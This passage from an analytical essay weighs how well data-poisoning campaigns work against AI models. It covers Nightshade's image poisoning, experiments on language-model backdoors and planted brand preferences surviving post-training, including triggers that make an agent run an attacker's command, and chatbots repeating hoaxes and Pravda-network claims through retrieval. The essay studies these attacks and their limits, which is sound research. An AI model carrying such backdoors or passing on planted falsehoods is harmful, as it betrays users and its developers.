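as small as possible, while keeping the visible change below a fixed limit. People still see a dog, and so do ordinary image classifiers. A generator that trains on the picture gets the features of a cat with a caption about a dog.

The theory of collective action described earlier suggests that poisoned examples would need to be about as numerous as the clean ones that contradict them. Nightshade needs far fewer, which Shan and colleagues attribute to how consistent the poison is. Clean pictures of dogs differ in breed, pose and lighting, so they push the model's parameters in somewhat different directions. Nightshade's dog pictures add up to a stronger push because they all move the parameters towards the same typical cat.

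### What the tests found

Shan and colleagues tested Nightshade on four models. They trained one from scratch on a million captioned pictures. The other three were publicly available models, Stable Diffusion V2, its successor SDXL, and DeepFloyd, which they trained further on 100,000 clean pictures mixed with poisoned ones. They targeted 121 concepts, including everyday objects and art styles, then used an image classifier and human judges to check whether the models still drew what the prompt described.

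In the model they trained from scratch, each concept had on average about 2,260 related clean pictures, and around 50 poisoned ones were enough to spoil the model's pictures of that concept. When the researchers added more clean pictures of a concept, the number of poisoned pictures needed for a success rate above 90 per cent rose in proportion. It averaged about 2 per cent of the clean pictures related to the concept, which are a small part of the dataset. In the 250-document result for language models, by contrast, extra clean text made almost no difference.

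The best-known result is that fewer than 100 poisoned pictures can corrupt a concept in SDXL. SDXL was trained on hundreds of millions of pictures, but in this test the poison was mixed with only 100,000 new ones. If those were typical of LAION-Aesthetic, in which dragons have a semantic frequency of 0.104 per cent, about 104 of them were related to dragons, and 100 poisoned dragons would be nearly half of all the dragons in the new material. It is still impressive that the poison could override what SDXL had already learned, but the test is much more like updating a finished model with a small new collection than training a new model on everything a developer has.

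The damage also spread to related concepts. When the researchers poisoned "dog", the model drew puppies and wolves badly, and poisoning "fantasy art" affected prompts for dragons. Concepts with little connection to the target were barely affected. This spillover makes each poisoned picture more useful to the protester, but clean pictures of wolves and puppies also teach the model something about dogs. That is presumably why the required amount of poison depends on all the related pictures, not just those with the exact word in the caption.

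Shan and colleagues also attacked many concepts in SDXL at once, and this is the strongest evidence in the campaigners' favour. With 250 concepts poisoned, the model's pictures were about as poor as a 2017 image generator's, even for prompts nobody had targeted. With 500, they were hardly better than random noise. Ben Zhao calls this "model implosion" in University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine*. A few hundred documents did not cause such general degradation in language models.

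The total amount of poison was large, though. If the researchers used 100 poisoned pictures for each of the 250 concepts, they used 25,000 in all, a fifth of the pictures used in the further training. A protest is unlikely to supply a fifth of a developer's pictures. A smaller share might be enough in a full-sized dataset if the 2 per cent ratio holds there, but the researchers didn't test this by training a model on hundreds of millions of pictures.

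### Portraits, dragons and aliens

The table uses the 2 per cent ratio to estimate how many poisoned pictures a campaign would need for each of three concepts, first in LAION-Aesthetic and then in a collection the size of LAION-5B (5.8 billion pictures). It assumes that each concept is equally common in both.

| Concept | Related pictures in 600 million | Poison needed | Poison needed in 5.8 billion |
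|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait (3.28%) | 19.7 million | 394,000 | 3.8 million |
| Dragon (0.104%) | 624,000 | 12,500 | 121,000 |
| Alien (0.012%) | 72,000 | 1,440 | 13,900 |

Poisoning the concept "alien" takes less than a two-hundredth as many pictures as poisoning "portrait". The number needed still grows with the dataset, so a developer who collects ten times as many pictures raises it about tenfold for every concept. Protesters would need about 3.1 million poisoned pictures, or 0.5 per cent of the smaller dataset, to poison 250 concepts as common as "dragon".

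The number of altered pictures is much harder to establish. Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025) reported more than 2 million downloads of Nightshade and more than 5 million of Glaze by March 2025, which appears to be the latest separate figure for Nightshade. University of Chicago Magazine's undated article gives almost seven million for Glaze. If that figure is from about the same time as the University of Cambridge's June 2025 total of almost nine million for both tools, Nightshade was still at roughly 2 million.

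Suppose that each of 2 million downloads produced one altered picture in the 600-million-picture dataset, and that these pictures covered subjects in the same proportions as the rest of the dataset. Altered pictures would then make up about 0.33 per cent of the pictures of any subject, a sixth of the tested ratio. But illustrators draw some subjects more than others. If one altered picture in 20 showed a dragon, there would be 100,000 altered dragon pictures, eight times the number needed. In a dataset of 5.8 billion pictures, 100,000 would be slightly too few.

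These assumptions are generous, since many people who download a tool never use it and crawlers miss many pictures. The calculation also assumes that all the altered dragon pictures teach the model the same wrong image. They would presumably work less well if some taught it that dragons look like hats and others that they look like cakes. Even so, the illustrators are within reach of the required amount for some subjects, while Poison Fountain is short by a factor of more than a thousand on a similarly generous estimate.

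Owners of famous characters have even better prospects, because a studio controls many of the pictures of its own characters and could poison a large share of them without recruiting anyone. Fan art and copies made before the studio began poisoning would weaken the effect. Shan and colleagues suggest that Disney could apply Nightshade to its pictures of Cinderella and coordinate with others to poison a more general concept such as mermaids. Chicago magazine reports that entertainment companies that want to protect their intellectual property have contacted Zhao's lab.

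### Newer image models

The four models in Nightshade's tests date from 2023 or earlier. Developers have since changed the size of their datasets, how they caption pictures and how they design models.

Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, say that image generators train on hundreds of millions to billions of captioned pictures. Companies that sell access to image generators rarely publish the exact size of their training sets or describe their filters in detail, so we can't say which column of the table is closer for the best current models. LAION-5B was complete by 2022, and the first public version of Nightshade came out in January 2024, so developers that rely on older collections will find little or no Nightshade in them.

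Captions have changed as well. Web pictures often have captions that are short and careless or unrelated to what they show. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) describes current generators as training on detailed captions written by vision-language models, which generate text from images. A developer who replaces every caption removes any false ones that protesters wrote, but Nightshade doesn't use false captions.

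Shan and colleagues tested this defence by discarding the original captions and having BLIP, a captioning model, write new ones. The attack's success rate fell by less than six percentage points, because BLIP usually recognised the subject of a poisoned picture, much as a person would, and used the same word for it as the original caption. Similarly, product claims survived when a language model rewrote poisoned web pages.

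Longer captions might also weaken Nightshade by linking each picture to more concepts. A web caption might mention only the dragon in a picture, while a machine-written one also mentions the castle, the river and the knight. Each concept would then have more clean pictures than the LAION figures suggest, and protesters would need more poison to reach 2 per cent. Shan and colleagues measured concept sparsity using ordinary web captions, so their percentages for how often concepts appear may be too low for a dataset with detailed captions.

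Wu and colleagues at the Chicago lab also attacked a new target, machine-written captions, by altering pictures so that they looked normal to people but led the captioning model to describe something else. The developer's software then attaches the wrong caption to the picture, and the generator learns from it as if someone had mislabelled it by hand. A small number of such pictures changed the behaviour of the image generators the team trained.

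Wu and colleagues also tried the attack on commercial captioning services from Google and Microsoft, without access to their inner workings, and it succeeded more than 73 per cent of the time. The result makes it more plausible that poison can get into a modern training process, but these services describe pictures rather than generate them. The researchers found that defences can be effective, although attackers can adapt to get round them. They expect a continuing contest between attackers and defenders that lowers the quality of training data and makes image models more expensive to develop.

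Artists who install Nightshade don't get this newer attack. The latest version on University of Chicago's *Download Nightshade* (2024) is 1.0.2, a fix for Mac computers from April 2024. In May 2026, the page still listed a tool combining Nightshade with Glaze as a future release. The lab has kept Glaze more up to date. Version 2.2, announced on University of Chicago's *Glaze*, supports Nvidia's newer graphics cards.

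Nightshade's age matters because it imitates features computed by a particular extractor. In the 2023 tests, which used models of the same generation, the attack was weaker when the poisoner's model differed from the developer's, but it usually still worked. Newer generators often have different feature extractors, and pixel changes that make an older extractor produce cat-like features may have much less effect on a newer one.

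We also have little evidence about models trained from scratch at full size. The Nightshade tests included only one model trained from scratch, on about a million images. Running that test on a current generator would take a great deal of computing, so a university lab could probably only test the attack by continuing to train a released model.

Detecting poisoned pictures could also reduce their effect on any of these models. In tests, *LightShed*, a tool from 2025, recognised 99.98 per cent of Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean ones. Martin and colleagues found that using Glaze and Nightshade together makes a picture easier to detect.

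Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether Nightshade had affected a commercial generator. Chicago magazine describes how a model's cars would gradually come to look like cows, but it names no commercial generator in which this has happened. Someone who noticed a generator drawing poor dragons couldn't easily tell whether the cause was Nightshade, a shortage of good dragon pictures or a change in the model's design. The developer could compare versions and inspect the data, but would have little reason to announce that the poison had worked.

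### The makers and their critics

DailyAI reported that most reactions supported the artists, but that some critics likened Nightshade to a cyberattack on AI models. The team answered that the tool is meant to raise the price of unlicensed data. Zhao's talk of models imploding fits a little awkwardly with that aim, though the two are consistent if implosion is meant as a threat that developers can avoid by paying. The published tests don't settle whether Nightshade could seriously damage the models developers are building now.

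Another worry is that poisoned pictures could harm useful AI. At a convention in Chicago, an audience member asked Zhao whether Nightshade might interfere with older kinds of AI, such as classifiers, and Zhao said it wouldn't at all. Zhao considers many uses of these older systems beneficial, including climate modelling, drug research and car safety, and distinguishes them from image generators. The answer is plausible for classifiers that are already trained, since Nightshade is designed to let them still recognise the subject of the picture. It is less reassuring for people who use image generators for harmless purposes, or for a small developer who trains on a public dataset without knowing what is in it.

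Soon after the lab released Glaze, someone added it to a list of viruses, and computers began to flag downloads as malware. Zhao blames "tech bros", but nobody knows who did it. Zhao also told Chicago magazine that conversations at research conferences can be awkward, because Google, Meta and other companies investing in generative AI pay for much of the field's research.

Heather Zheng, who leads the lab with Zhao, says the opposition doesn't matter to her. She would rather see the two tools as a way of telling young people that they have agency. Nightshade could do that without damaging any models, but artists who use it to keep their style from being copied need more than a message. The lab advises artists at risk of mimicry to apply Glaze as well as Nightshade.

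## Whether poison survives later training

Protesters' pages reach a model almost entirely through pretraining, so users can notice an effect only if what the model learns from those pages survives post-training.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on text that was 0.1 per cent poison. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after post-training, including one that used no trigger and biased the models' comparisons of products and facts. The fourth, a backdoor meant to make models comply with harmful requests, did not. In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers trained models to write secure or exploitable code depending on the year given in the prompt. Safety training failed to remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. But the researchers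 had trained it in directly, which web protesters can't do.

### A planted brand preference

Graf and colleagues estimated how many planted comments would reach a corpus, and also trained models on text that already contained the poison. The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual ratio. The poison made up 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 per cent of the tokens and consisted of short comparisons that always favoured one of two rival companies, such as two carmakers or two aircraft makers.

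The researchers then put each model through instruction tuning, the part of post-training that uses example answers, with ordinary conversations and safety examples that contained no poison. To measure the preference, they took new statements that favoured one company, swapped the company names, and checked which version the model gave a higher probability. A model with no preference would score about 50 per cent, and the clean models scored between 51 and 57.

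The table shows how many points the poisoned models scored above clean models of the same size when the poison share was 0.1 per cent.

| Parameters | Shift after pretraining | Shift after instruction tuning | Share of the shift left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

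Pretraining shifted every model by about the same amount, but the larger models lost more of the shift afterwards, even though they had trained on more poison. Poison made up the same share of each model's training data, so the largest model trained on about 52 million poisoned tokens and the smallest on 2.6 million.

After instruction tuning, a hundredfold increase in poison made no measurable difference to the largest model. Its shift was 2.3 points at a poison share of 0.001 per cent, 3.3 at 0.01 and 2.6 at 0.1. Gaps of a point or two may be due to chance, since the test used only 20 new statements for each of three pairs of companies. Chance may also explain why the model with 709 million parameters kept less of its shift than the one with 1.3 billion.

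Before instruction tuning, belief manipulation seems to depend more on the number of poisoned tokens than on their share of the training data. The 709-million-parameter model trained on about 280,000 poisoned tokens at the lowest share, and its preference shifted by 11.1 points. The smallest model trained on about 260,000 at the middle share, with only an eleventh as much clean text, and shifted by 9.5 points. Another pair fits less well, since about 600,000 poisoned tokens moved the 150-million-parameter model by 16 points, while about 520,000 moved the largest by 11.2. Extra clean text probably dilutes a planted preference a little, but much less than proportionally.

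The researchers drew the poison for each run from only 40 short texts, so at the highest share the largest model must have trained on each text more than 20,000 times. This repetition favored the poison, since a developer who removes duplicates would have deleted nearly all the copies. The preference still faded after instruction tuning, which makes the result more discouraging for protesters.

Poison written as plain prose, as most invented news stories and technical pages are, survived instruction tuning less well than poison written as dialogue. The plain-prose poison shifted the two largest models by about 17 and 18 points after pretraining, but after instruction tuning the shifts were close to zero (0.1 and −0.3).

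### Backdoors after clean post-training

The backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted lasted much better through three stages of post-training, all with clean data. The models first trained on about 144,000 example answers, roughly half of them about using a computer's command line. They then trained on 9,369 pairs of better and worse replies to safety-related requests, and finally on 200 command-line tasks that a computer could check.

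With the more effective kind of trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the attacker's command in 30.2 per cent of test cases after pretraining. This rose to 92.0 per cent after training on example answers, and was 91.3 per cent after training on preference pairs and 92.7 per cent at the end. Clean training made the backdoor more effective at first because a newly pretrained model hasn't learned the conversation format the tests used. The example answers taught it to act as an agent, and the planted behaviour then appeared in its actions.

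The poison's success rate rose with model size, and differences in exposure can't explain the rise, because all three models were trained on the same amount of text and poison. But chance also affected the results, since three training runs of the middle-sized model that differed only in their random seeds ended with success rates from about 24 to 84 per cent.

These success rates count a prompt as a success if the backdoor works on any of 32 tries. On a single try, it worked on the largest model 50.9 per cent of the time with the more effective trigger and 1.8 per cent of the time with the other. If every prompt had the same 1.8 per cent chance on each try, about 44 per cent of prompts would succeed within 32 tries. The actual figure was 10.5 per cent, so the less effective trigger must work fairly often on a few prompts and almost never on the rest.

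All these figures also come from the more effective of two ways of writing the poison. With the other, the attack's final success rate on the largest model was at most 3.2 per cent, even over 32 tries. An attacker who doesn't know how to write the poison may therefore fall well short of the headline result.

These runs used about 500,000 poisoned documents. When the researchers used fewer with the weaker trigger, the attack's success rate on the largest model fell to 0.8 per cent of prompts with 50,000 documents and 1.4 per cent with 2,500. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the researchers attribute the higher rate with fewer documents to noise. With 2,500 documents, about one try in 1,400 succeeded.

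They also tried 250 documents, the number that was enough for the gibberish backdoor, in five runs across the three sizes. The backdoor never worked after post-training. This significantly limits what campaigners can conclude from the gibberish experiment, although running a command is harder to teach than gibberish. We also can't tell from these runs whether post-training removed the backdoor or 250 documents had never planted it.

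The poisoned models' ordinary ability was still unharmed after post-training. At the largest size, poisoned models produced exactly the right command 11.5 per cent of the time, compared with 11.9 per cent for clean models. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06 per cent of tries.

### What clean training removes

Souly and colleagues tested whether training on clean data weakens a backdoor. They planted one in Pythia that makes it switch from English to German, then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 batches, or about 3.6 billion tokens. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier training. They tried only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about which kind makes a backdoor last longest.

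In another run, the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean text, so going from 1,000 to 10,000 clean batches would lower it only about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Clean pretraining also made the backdoor more precise. Just after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched language for phrases that merely resembled the trigger, but it soon stopped, so a developer would be less likely to find the backdoor by accident.

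Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor much more effectively. When the researchers put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the backdoor's success rate in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct close to zero, however many poisoned examples came first. They also imitated safety training by teaching models to answer in English even when the question was in German. About 100 such examples cut the success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 per cent, and 2,000 cut it almost to zero in Pythia.

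The researchers could target that imitation of safety training unusually well because they knew that the backdoor produced German. A developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't choose examples of the opposite behaviour. The GPT-3.5 Turbo backdoor also came from fine-tuning, which may have changed relatively few of the model's parameters and made the backdoor easier to remove.

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* that an inactive backdoor may still be present in a model. They fine-tuned four open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Poisoning 2 per cent of the refusal examples, about 90 examples, made the attack succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. Training on clean human preference data then reduced the success rate to almost zero in every model.

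The researchers repeated one kind of preference training with poisoned data. The poison did almost nothing to a model without an earlier backdoor, but it reactivated an existing backdoor in the three larger models. They conclude that clean preference training had deactivated the backdoor without erasing it. This matters for developers who get later training data from outside suppliers, but it helps a web protester very little, because someone else would have to poison that later data for the same purpose.

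Models also keep traces of individual pages. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) compared documents that a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model, had read once with similar documents it had never read. Given one of each, a statistical test could identify the document the model had read about 77 per cent of the time before post-training and 70 per cent afterwards, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. By the most direct measure, about nine-tenths of the difference between the two kinds of document remained after post-training. So post-training doesn't erase what a model absorbed from the web, but a faint statistical trace of a false story doesn't mean the model will repeat the story to users.

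### Why preferences faded and backdoors grew

Graf and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both poisoned 0.1 per cent of the text, but larger models kept less of a planted brand preference and more of a planted backdoor. The backdoor's trigger probably explains much of this difference. Clean post-training data almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to directly change how the model behaves when the trigger appears. A brand preference affects ordinary answers, which instruction tuning is mainly meant to change.

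That doesn't explain why model size would have opposite effects. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. Larger models may also be better at separating how web pages describe a brand from how an assistant answers questions. If so, the preference would weaken in conversation but might still show when the model continues a web page. Graf and colleagues tested their tuned models only in the conversation format, so their results can't settle this.

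The two experiments also measured success differently. Hu and colleagues count a behaviour that appears once in 32 tries as a full success, while Graf and colleagues count a slight remaining preference as only a slight shift. The model sizes barely overlap either. Hu and colleagues' smallest model had 0.6 billion parameters, and most of the growth they saw came in models larger than any Graf and colleagues tested.

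A trigger doesn't guarantee that poison survives later training, as the failed 2024 backdoor for harmful requests showed. Safety training includes many examples of refusing such requests, so it trains the model on the behaviour the poison was meant to change, as later training did in Sanderson and colleagues' experiment. But Zhang, Rando and colleagues thought their models might have been too weak to learn the behaviour properly, since the trigger often made them write incoherent text. The models in Anthropic's 2024 work kept their backdoors through safety training, so training on good behaviour without the trigger doesn't always remove a backdoor.

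Effects without a trigger don't always fade, either. The biased comparisons in the 2024 experiment survived two stages of post-training, and the researchers saw no clear effect of model size. The amount of poison doesn't explain why Graf and colleagues got a different result. The 2024 experiment used roughly a million tokens of poison for each of 100 comparisons, while the largest of the 2026 models was trained on about 52 million tokens about a single pair of companies. The difference may come from how the two teams did their post-training or how they measured the bias.

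Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found lasting effects from text on a much broader theme, the behaviour of AI systems. In models with 6.9 billion parameters, adding synthetic documents about AI behaving badly to the training data made the models misbehave more often, while adding documents about AI behaving well cut their misbehaviour score from 45 to 9 per cent. Post-training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. The researchers controlled the corpus and could add as many documents on one theme as they liked, which protesters can't do.

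Whether a protest campaign's poison survives depends largely on how much post-training gives models practice at the skill the campaign is trying to spoil. This is a problem for Poison Fountain. Developers want their models to write working code, so they train them on good examples and on tasks where a computer runs the result. That is much closer to Souly and colleagues' well-aimed training than to ordinary clean text, and I expect it to correct many of the bugs a model learned from the web.

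Post-training would counter the invented stories on r/poisonAI less directly, because few of its examples are likely to mention the people in them. Graf and colleagues' results suggest that most of the effect would fade anyway, while the 2024 results suggest that some of it might last. A story also has to appear often enough in the corpus for the model to learn anything from it, and most are unlikely to, because public archives contain little protest material.

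### What remains untested at frontier size

The largest models in this line of work that went through both poisoned pretraining and full post-training had 7 billion parameters and were pretrained on 100 billion tokens. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens is 150 times as large. Souly and colleagues trained larger models, with 13 billion parameters, but didn't put them through post-training.

Hu and colleagues saw no sign of attack success levelling off as their models grew, and they expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. That is a reasonable guess for backdoors, but it rests on three model sizes, all trained with the same share of poison. At 0.1 per cent, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would contain 15 billion poisoned tokens, far more than any current protest could supply. If survival depends on the number of poisoned documents instead, an organised attacker could succeed with much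 less poison. The few runs with small numbers of documents are too noisy to settle whether the share or the number matters.

Many frontier developers also add a stage between pretraining and post-training in which the model reads mostly high-quality text. Hu and colleagues say the effect of this stage on poison is unknown. Their final training stage used only 200 practice tasks. A frontier developer presumably uses vastly more, and the extra practice could either weaken a backdoor or, as the example answers did, give the model new ways to act on it.

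The behaviours in these experiments were also simple: gibberish, a change of language, a fixed command or a preference between two names. Hu and colleagues specifically say they haven't shown that poisoning can make a model add subtle flaws tailored to each program it edits. Poison Fountain's makers would need a similar effect without a trigger. None of these experiments put a model trained on ordinary faulty code through post-training.

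Zhang, Rando and colleagues proposed that developers plant harmless backdoors, making up various shares of the training data, in their own large training runs and check which ones still work at the end. A university lab can't afford to pretrain a frontier model for this, but a company already training one could add the test at little cost.

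## What poisoned pages have changed in products people use

Several AI products have publicly repeated planted falsehoods. In the best-known cases, the product almost certainly fetched a bad page while answering, and the model behind it hadn't changed.

The difference matters to protesters because a falsehood retrieved from a website is much easier to get rid of than one the model has learned. A company can block the website as soon as it hears of the problem. If the model has learned the falsehood, the company has to train it out or filter the answers, and until then the falsehood can appear in every product that uses the model.

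### Telling retrieval from training

The simplest way to test where a chatbot's falsehood came from is to ask the question again with web search switched off. If the falsehood disappears, it probably came from retrieval. If it remains, the model may have learned it in training, or it may be making something up because the question assumes the falsehood is true. A chatbot that gives a date when asked when Trump died of rabies might do the same for any politician, so a careful tester would also ask about one who has not been the subject of a death hoax.

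Dates also help show whether a page could have affected a model's training. Training data ends at a cutoff date, usually some months before release, and many developers publish that date. Only pages that went online before the cutoff could have affected the training, though they didn't necessarily do so.

If anyone can download the model, testers can also look for memorised text. They give the model the opening sentence of an article and check whether it continues in the original words. This works best on a base model, which has had pretraining but no post-training, because an assistant tends to reply to the text instead of continuing it. A long word-for-word match is hard to explain unless the model trained on the article or a copy of it.

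Retrieved pages can change a model's answers a great deal without changing the model. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, gave models articles from one country's state media and asked them about territorial disputes. The answers shifted towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English and so aimed at foreigners. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes research in which a retrieved snippet of only 13 words was often enough to make an AI agent pass on spam. By contrast, Graf and colleagues trained small models on hundreds of thousands of poisoned tokens to move their brand preferences by about ten points.

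### Trump and the rabies story

DuckDuckGo's false answer about Trump's death is the best-known success of any protest group that targets text. It came from a feature called Search Assist. According to DuckDuckGo's help pages, Search Assist scans the web for relevant content, writes a short answer from what it finds and links to one or two sources.

AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) lists two sources behind the Trump answer, a false article on a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) describes WKNA49 as a fake news site that appears to run largely on AI, and says the site took the story from r/poisonAI. The story therefore seems to have passed from Reddit to WKNA49 and then to DuckDuckGo. The site also misled at least one journalist, at Tom's Guide, who called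 it an official news channel.

So the Reddit group had help, apparently by luck. Neither of the two cited sources was one of its posts, and we don't know whether Search Assist would have repeated the story if WKNA49 hadn't made it look like news.

The age of the models, like the short delay, suggests that the false answer came from retrieval rather than training. Dellinger lists five models that DuckDuckGo was using, all from other companies. Three of them (Claude 4.5 Haiku, Mistral Small 3 and gpt-oss-120b) came out in 2025, before the Reddit group existed. The other two were already in use when the false answer appeared. None of the five is likely to have been trained on the story, although AdNews wrote that DuckDuckGo's model "absorbed" it.

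DuckDuckGo said Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked". It corrected the result and promised updates. Since DuckDuckGo doesn't train the models behind Search Assist, the correction must have changed what the feature retrieved or displayed.

It's less clear how many people could have seen the answer by accident. Futurism's screenshot shows it in response to a search for "when did trump die of rabies". That wording presupposes his death, and few people would type it unless they knew the joke. AdNews reports that the answer also appeared when users asked whether the president was dead. That would be much more serious, but AdNews gives no screenshot or count.

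### The hot-dog champion

Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, created the hot-dog hoax that Schneier described. In February 2026, Germain published a page on a personal website that ranked technology reporters by their performance at an invented championship in South Dakota, with Germain in first place. Google's Gemini app, the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results, and ChatGPT all repeated the ranking, but Claude didn't.

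The chatbots picked up the ranking in less than a day, which suggested that they were retrieving the page. Some had said the ranking might be a joke, so Germain added a line saying it wasn't satire, and for a while their answers seemed to treat it more seriously. Editing a website doesn't change a model's parameters, so this change also points to retrieval.

The comments under Schneier's post contain similar evidence. Less than four hours after the post went up, a reader pasted in an answer from Grok, xAI's chatbot, that correctly described the ranking as a hoax and mentioned Schneier's blog. Retrieval can evidently pick up corrections as quickly as false claims.

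Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take the title from Germain with a similar article and failed. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain explains that more pages mentioned the first hoax by then. The BBC's own article had repeated the claim to debunk it, and several blogs had mentioned it. Notopoulos's article had to compete with all this coverage, which didn't exist when Germain published the first page.

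Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that Google's data on searches for the best hot-dog eaters among technology reporters shows a flat line. Nobody had asked the question, so nobody had written an honest answer, which is a strong reason not to read too much into the hoax.

But Germain also found companies using the same trick on serious subjects, influencing AI answers about health and personal finance, in one case with a fake study of a medical product. Germain also cites a study which found that in about 44 per cent of searches for the best product of some kind, ChatGPT drew on a post in which a company ranked itself first. Google and OpenAI told Germain they knew about the problem and were working on it.

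### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a much larger operation than any protest. Its more than 190 websites republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages, and they published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. Because the sites have few human readers, many researchers think the network mainly aims to reach AI systems, a tactic they call "LLM grooming".

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, brought the network to wide attention. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 per cent of the time. According to The Decoder, the test used 15 false stories that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. The chatbots debunked the stories in 48 per cent of answers and gave no clear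 answer in 18 per cent.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got very different results. On one day in April 2025, they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, repeating each prompt four times in each city, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5 per cent) supported a false claim. The chatbots cited a Pravda site in 34 answers (8 per cent), nearly all of them from Copilot, and only four of those answers used the link to support the falsehood.

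They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting a claim as repeated when the chatbot had flagged it as disinformation. But the choice of prompts can't explain the whole gap. Five of the 13 prompts came from NewsGuard, and they produced 160 answers. Even if all 21 bad answers had been among them, the rate for those prompts would have been 13 per cent, well under half of what NewsGuard found. The rest of the gap may come from how the two teams judged answers, or from the other chatbots NewsGuard included.

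The University of Technology Sydney published another sceptical account (UTS, 2025), by someone who had tried some of NewsGuard's prompts. ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the false stories and linked to fact-checkers. The writer concedes that this quick test is only anecdotal.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda citations to "data voids", subjects on which good sources have published little or nothing. The 34 citations came in reply to narrow questions that closely matched a Pravda story, such as questions on detailed claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. None came in reply to the three prompts about widely debunked claims. The researchers argue that if the network had influenced the chatbots broadly, its sites should have turned up in replies to all sorts of prompts.

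This is good evidence that the effect is narrow, but weaker evidence against manipulation, because a manipulator could look for such gaps and fill them. Lawfare describes how false stories exploit data voids by spreading through fringe websites until AI systems pick them up. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting such gaps. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could do this, but doubt that Pravda does, since it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

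The rabies story fits both accounts. There is plenty of honest writing about Trump, but none of it describes him dying of rabies, so a search for that would return mostly the hoax.

The dispute matters less to the integrity of frontier models than its publicity suggests, because neither test measured what the models had learned. Both figures, a third of answers and a twentieth, describe products with search. Alyukov and colleagues used the chatbots' ordinary web versions, which could search, and a citation to a Pravda site is a sign of retrieval. Sadeghi and Blachez also wrote that the network was infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data".

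### Pravda in Common Crawl

In *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab looked for signs that AI models had trained on material from several Russian and Chinese influence operations. Its researchers searched Common Crawl for the material, then gave the opening lines of known articles to the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, and checked whether the model reproduced the rest.

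| Material | In Common Crawl | Reproduced by Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda's English-language site | About 40,000 pages by November 2025 | Untested, as most pages are newer than the model's data |
| News site run by Doppelgänger, a Russian operation | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | No |
| Article from the Russian state broadcaster RT | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Websites of Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms | Many pages, but no article text in those checked | No |
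| Press release from a Chinese state broadcaster | Present, but not counted | Almost word for word |

Pravda's presence had grown quickly, from 37 pages a year earlier. But Common Crawl collects about 2 billion pages in each release, so even if all 40,000 pages had been in a single release, they would have made up 0.002 per cent of it, and a developer's filters would then have removed some of them.

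The evidence on Pravda shows only that its pages are available to developers who use Common Crawl, although DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised". The researchers couldn't check whether any model had learned from Pravda's articles, because Llama's training data ended in December 2023, before Pravda had published most of them.

The two passages that Llama reproduced are good evidence that it was trained on them, but both came from prominent publishers and had many copies in circulation. RT is a large broadcaster whose articles other sites reprint. PR Newswire, a commercial service, also carried the Chinese press release, so Llama may have learned it there. The researchers found no trace of Doppelgänger's thousands of pages. This fits the research on memorisation, which has repeatedly found that models are much more likely to recite text that appears many times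 in their training data, so a model is unlikely to recite a protester's page that exists in only one place.

A model can also recite an article without endorsing its claims. Llama completed the RT story, which accused the United States of running biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, when given the first sentence. DFRLab didn't report whether an assistant built on Llama would endorse the accusation if a user asked about it.

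### State media that models have learned

The best evidence that outsiders' publishing has changed commercial models concerns governments. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) concludes from six studies that government control of the media already influences models' answers through their training data. Waight and colleagues found Chinese state-coordinated media in public training corpora, then showed that further training on such material made models more favourable to the Chinese government. They also audited commercial models and compared countries. The training experiments matter most here because they rule out retrieval as the explanation.

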